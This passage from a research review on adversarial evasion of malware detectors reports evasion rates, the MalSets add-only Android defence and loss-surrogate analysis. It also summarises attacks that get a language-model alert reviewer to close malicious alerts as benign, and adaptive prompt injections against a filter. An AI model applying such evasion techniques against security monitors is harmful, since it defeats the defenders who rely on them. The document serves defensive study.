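When a detector was trained on pixel changes of up to 2, an attacker with the same limit evaded it 3.2% of the time. When the limit rose to 8, the evasion rate was 75.9%. Training on program edits gave no protection against pixel changes, and training on pixel changes gave little or none against program edits.

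The last column estimates the share of malware that the detector would catch under attack, by multiplying the share of unaltered malware it catches by the share of attacked files it still catches. Unlike the evasion rate, this estimate accounts for malware that the detector misses without any attack. It is probably optimistic, because it applies the same evasion rate to every file the detector catches, and the attacked files were ones that all nine versions recognised. The version in the bottom row has the lowest evasion rate for program edits, but it would catch less than half as much edited malware as the undefended detector. It also took 77 times as long to train, mostly because generating the edited files was slow. Training on edits to recent files alone is the only defence in the table that improves the estimate.

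Li and colleagues also varied the simulated pixel attacker's objective on the older files. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the detector's outputs on the altered and original files, so a large change in either direction counts. For a malicious file that the detector already misses with p = 0.1, raising p to 0.5 gives a larger divergence than lowering it to 0.01. The second attacker may therefore turn a difficult training example into an easier one.

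The measured difference was small. When the limit was 8 in both training and testing, the evasion rate was 12.1% with cross-entropy and 15.6% with the divergence, and each rate varied from month to month by more than the gap between them. Including attacks on the older files in training made a much larger difference. With a limit of 2, the evasion rate was 28.6% when only the recent files were attacked and 3.2% when cross-entropy attacks on the older files were added. The defender minimised cross-entropy in every case, so the experiment compares simulated attackers and does not test the surrogate.

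The program-editing attacker's search may also have been too weak. Li and colleagues ran the same search on another detector and evaded it more than 90% of the time, compared with 12.9% for their own undefended detector. They suggest that their network is insensitive to small local changes in the image, so the search gets little guidance on which edits to make. If so, the search may have missed edits that would have worked for some of the files. They argue that a much longer search would be impractical for a real attacker.

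One proposed defense combines detectors trained on different attacks and flags a file if any of them flags it. An attacker would then have to evade all of them at once, but the false alarms would add up. Two detectors with false-alarm rates of 1% each could have a combined rate of up to 2%, so the defender would have to raise the detectors' thresholds to stay within a cap of 1%.

### Android malware and attackers who only add content

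*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) takes the earlier idea of a score that never falls when a file gains features and applies it to malicious Android apps. Attackers usually only add harmless content to these apps, because removing anything might break the malware.

Many Android detectors describe an app by a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls, and first add up a contribution from each feature. Suppose an app's malicious features contribute 3 to the score and each added harmless feature contributes -0.5. Adding seven harmless features lowers the score to -0.5, and the detector misses the app even though it still has all its malicious features.

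MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, replaces this sum with a maximum. It works in three steps:

1. A network converts each feature into a list of numbers.
2. For each position in the list, the detector keeps the largest number that any feature produced.
3. A second network computes the score from these maxima, with a design that never lets the score fall when one of them rises.

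Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the score, even if the attacker knows all the weights.

The design also resolves the problem with convex losses for this attacker. The guarantee implies that if attackers can only add content, the unaltered version of a malicious app has the lowest score in its attack set. It therefore also has the largest loss in the set, for any surrogate that never increases with the margin. If benign apps stay unaltered, the robust surrogate risk equals the ordinary surrogate risk, and the robust error equals the ordinary error. All the fixed-data guarantees then still hold, and cross-entropy is as good a surrogate under attack as it is without one. The counterexample with a dip in the score cannot arise, because adding content never lowers a malicious app's score.

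The restriction can make the detector worse on unaltered apps, because if no feature can lower the score, no feature can serve as evidence that an app is harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector of this type whose detection rate was about 13% lower as a result. They report that MalSets avoids this loss and performs as well as the best existing detectors on unaltered apps. Its first network is unrestricted and can also process features that did not exist when the detector was trained. In their data set of 224,965 apps, 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year.

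None of the five families of attack tested evaded MalSets. Its design guarantees this for attacks that only add content, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The tests did not include attacks that remove or disguise existing features.

### Which studies can separate the causes?

When Li and colleagues kept the trained detector and the search method the same and raised only the pixel limit, from the 2 used in training to 8, evasion rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. This is the clearest evidence that attacks missing from training matter. The 3.2% is also some evidence that the search used in training was not too weak, because few attacks within the old limit succeeded even though testing used 20 steps of PGD and training used only 5. A different kind of search might still have found more.

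McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, separately tested two weaknesses in how seven Android malware detectors were trained, a poor search for attacks and the omission of some changes an attacker could make. After training against one simulated attacker, the detectors missed 35.6% of the malware that attacker altered, but 62.4% when a better search chose from the same permitted changes. Training against the better search reduced both figures to below 17%. In a second experiment, training used only half of the permitted changes. The better search then evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, and 91.3% when it could use all of them. A better search in training therefore helped a great deal, but gave little protection against changes that training had left out.

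Giving an attacker more attempts can have the same effect as a better search. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied a language model that reviews security alerts and closes those it considers benign. The model closed some attacks without any interference. Of the rest, an attacker who could see its verdicts got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 86%, so some attacks were probably much harder to disguise than others. A test that allowed only one attempt would have found less than half of the evasions that succeeded within eight.

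Liu and colleagues' experiments do not separate the causes as clearly. The training paraphrases are worded differently from the adaptive attacks and were not optimised against the filter. A low success rate after hardening shows that such training can work, but either difference could explain the attacks that still succeed. To separate the two, an experimenter could optimise the training paraphrases against the filter while keeping the same language model and seven styles.

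None of these experiments varies the defender's loss alone. Liu and colleagues use cross-entropy for every value of α, and Li and colleagues use it for every defence. The seven detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested have different losses, but they also have different designs, so either could explain a difference in performance between two of them. The failure of convex losses under attack may contribute to the gaps in all these studies, but the results don't show whether it does.

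Measuring the loss on attacked inputs would help narrow down why some attacks still succeed. With α = 0.01 and paraphrases, 3.8% of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. If an attack can succeed only when the filter misses at least one malicious sentence, then at a threshold of 0.5 the total cross-entropy over an attack's malicious sentences averages at least 0.038 × ln 2, or 0.026. If the same average is far below 0.026 on the training paraphrases, the filter catches nearly all the attacks it was trained on, and the misses come from wordings that training did not cover. If it is well above 0.026, training did not bring the loss close to zero. The surrogate might be at fault, but the network might also be too small, or some malicious and benign sentences might be indistinguishable to the filter. Testing the surrogate would then require comparing convex and non-convex losses directly, as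 described earlier, on the same paraphrases and at equal false-alarm rates.
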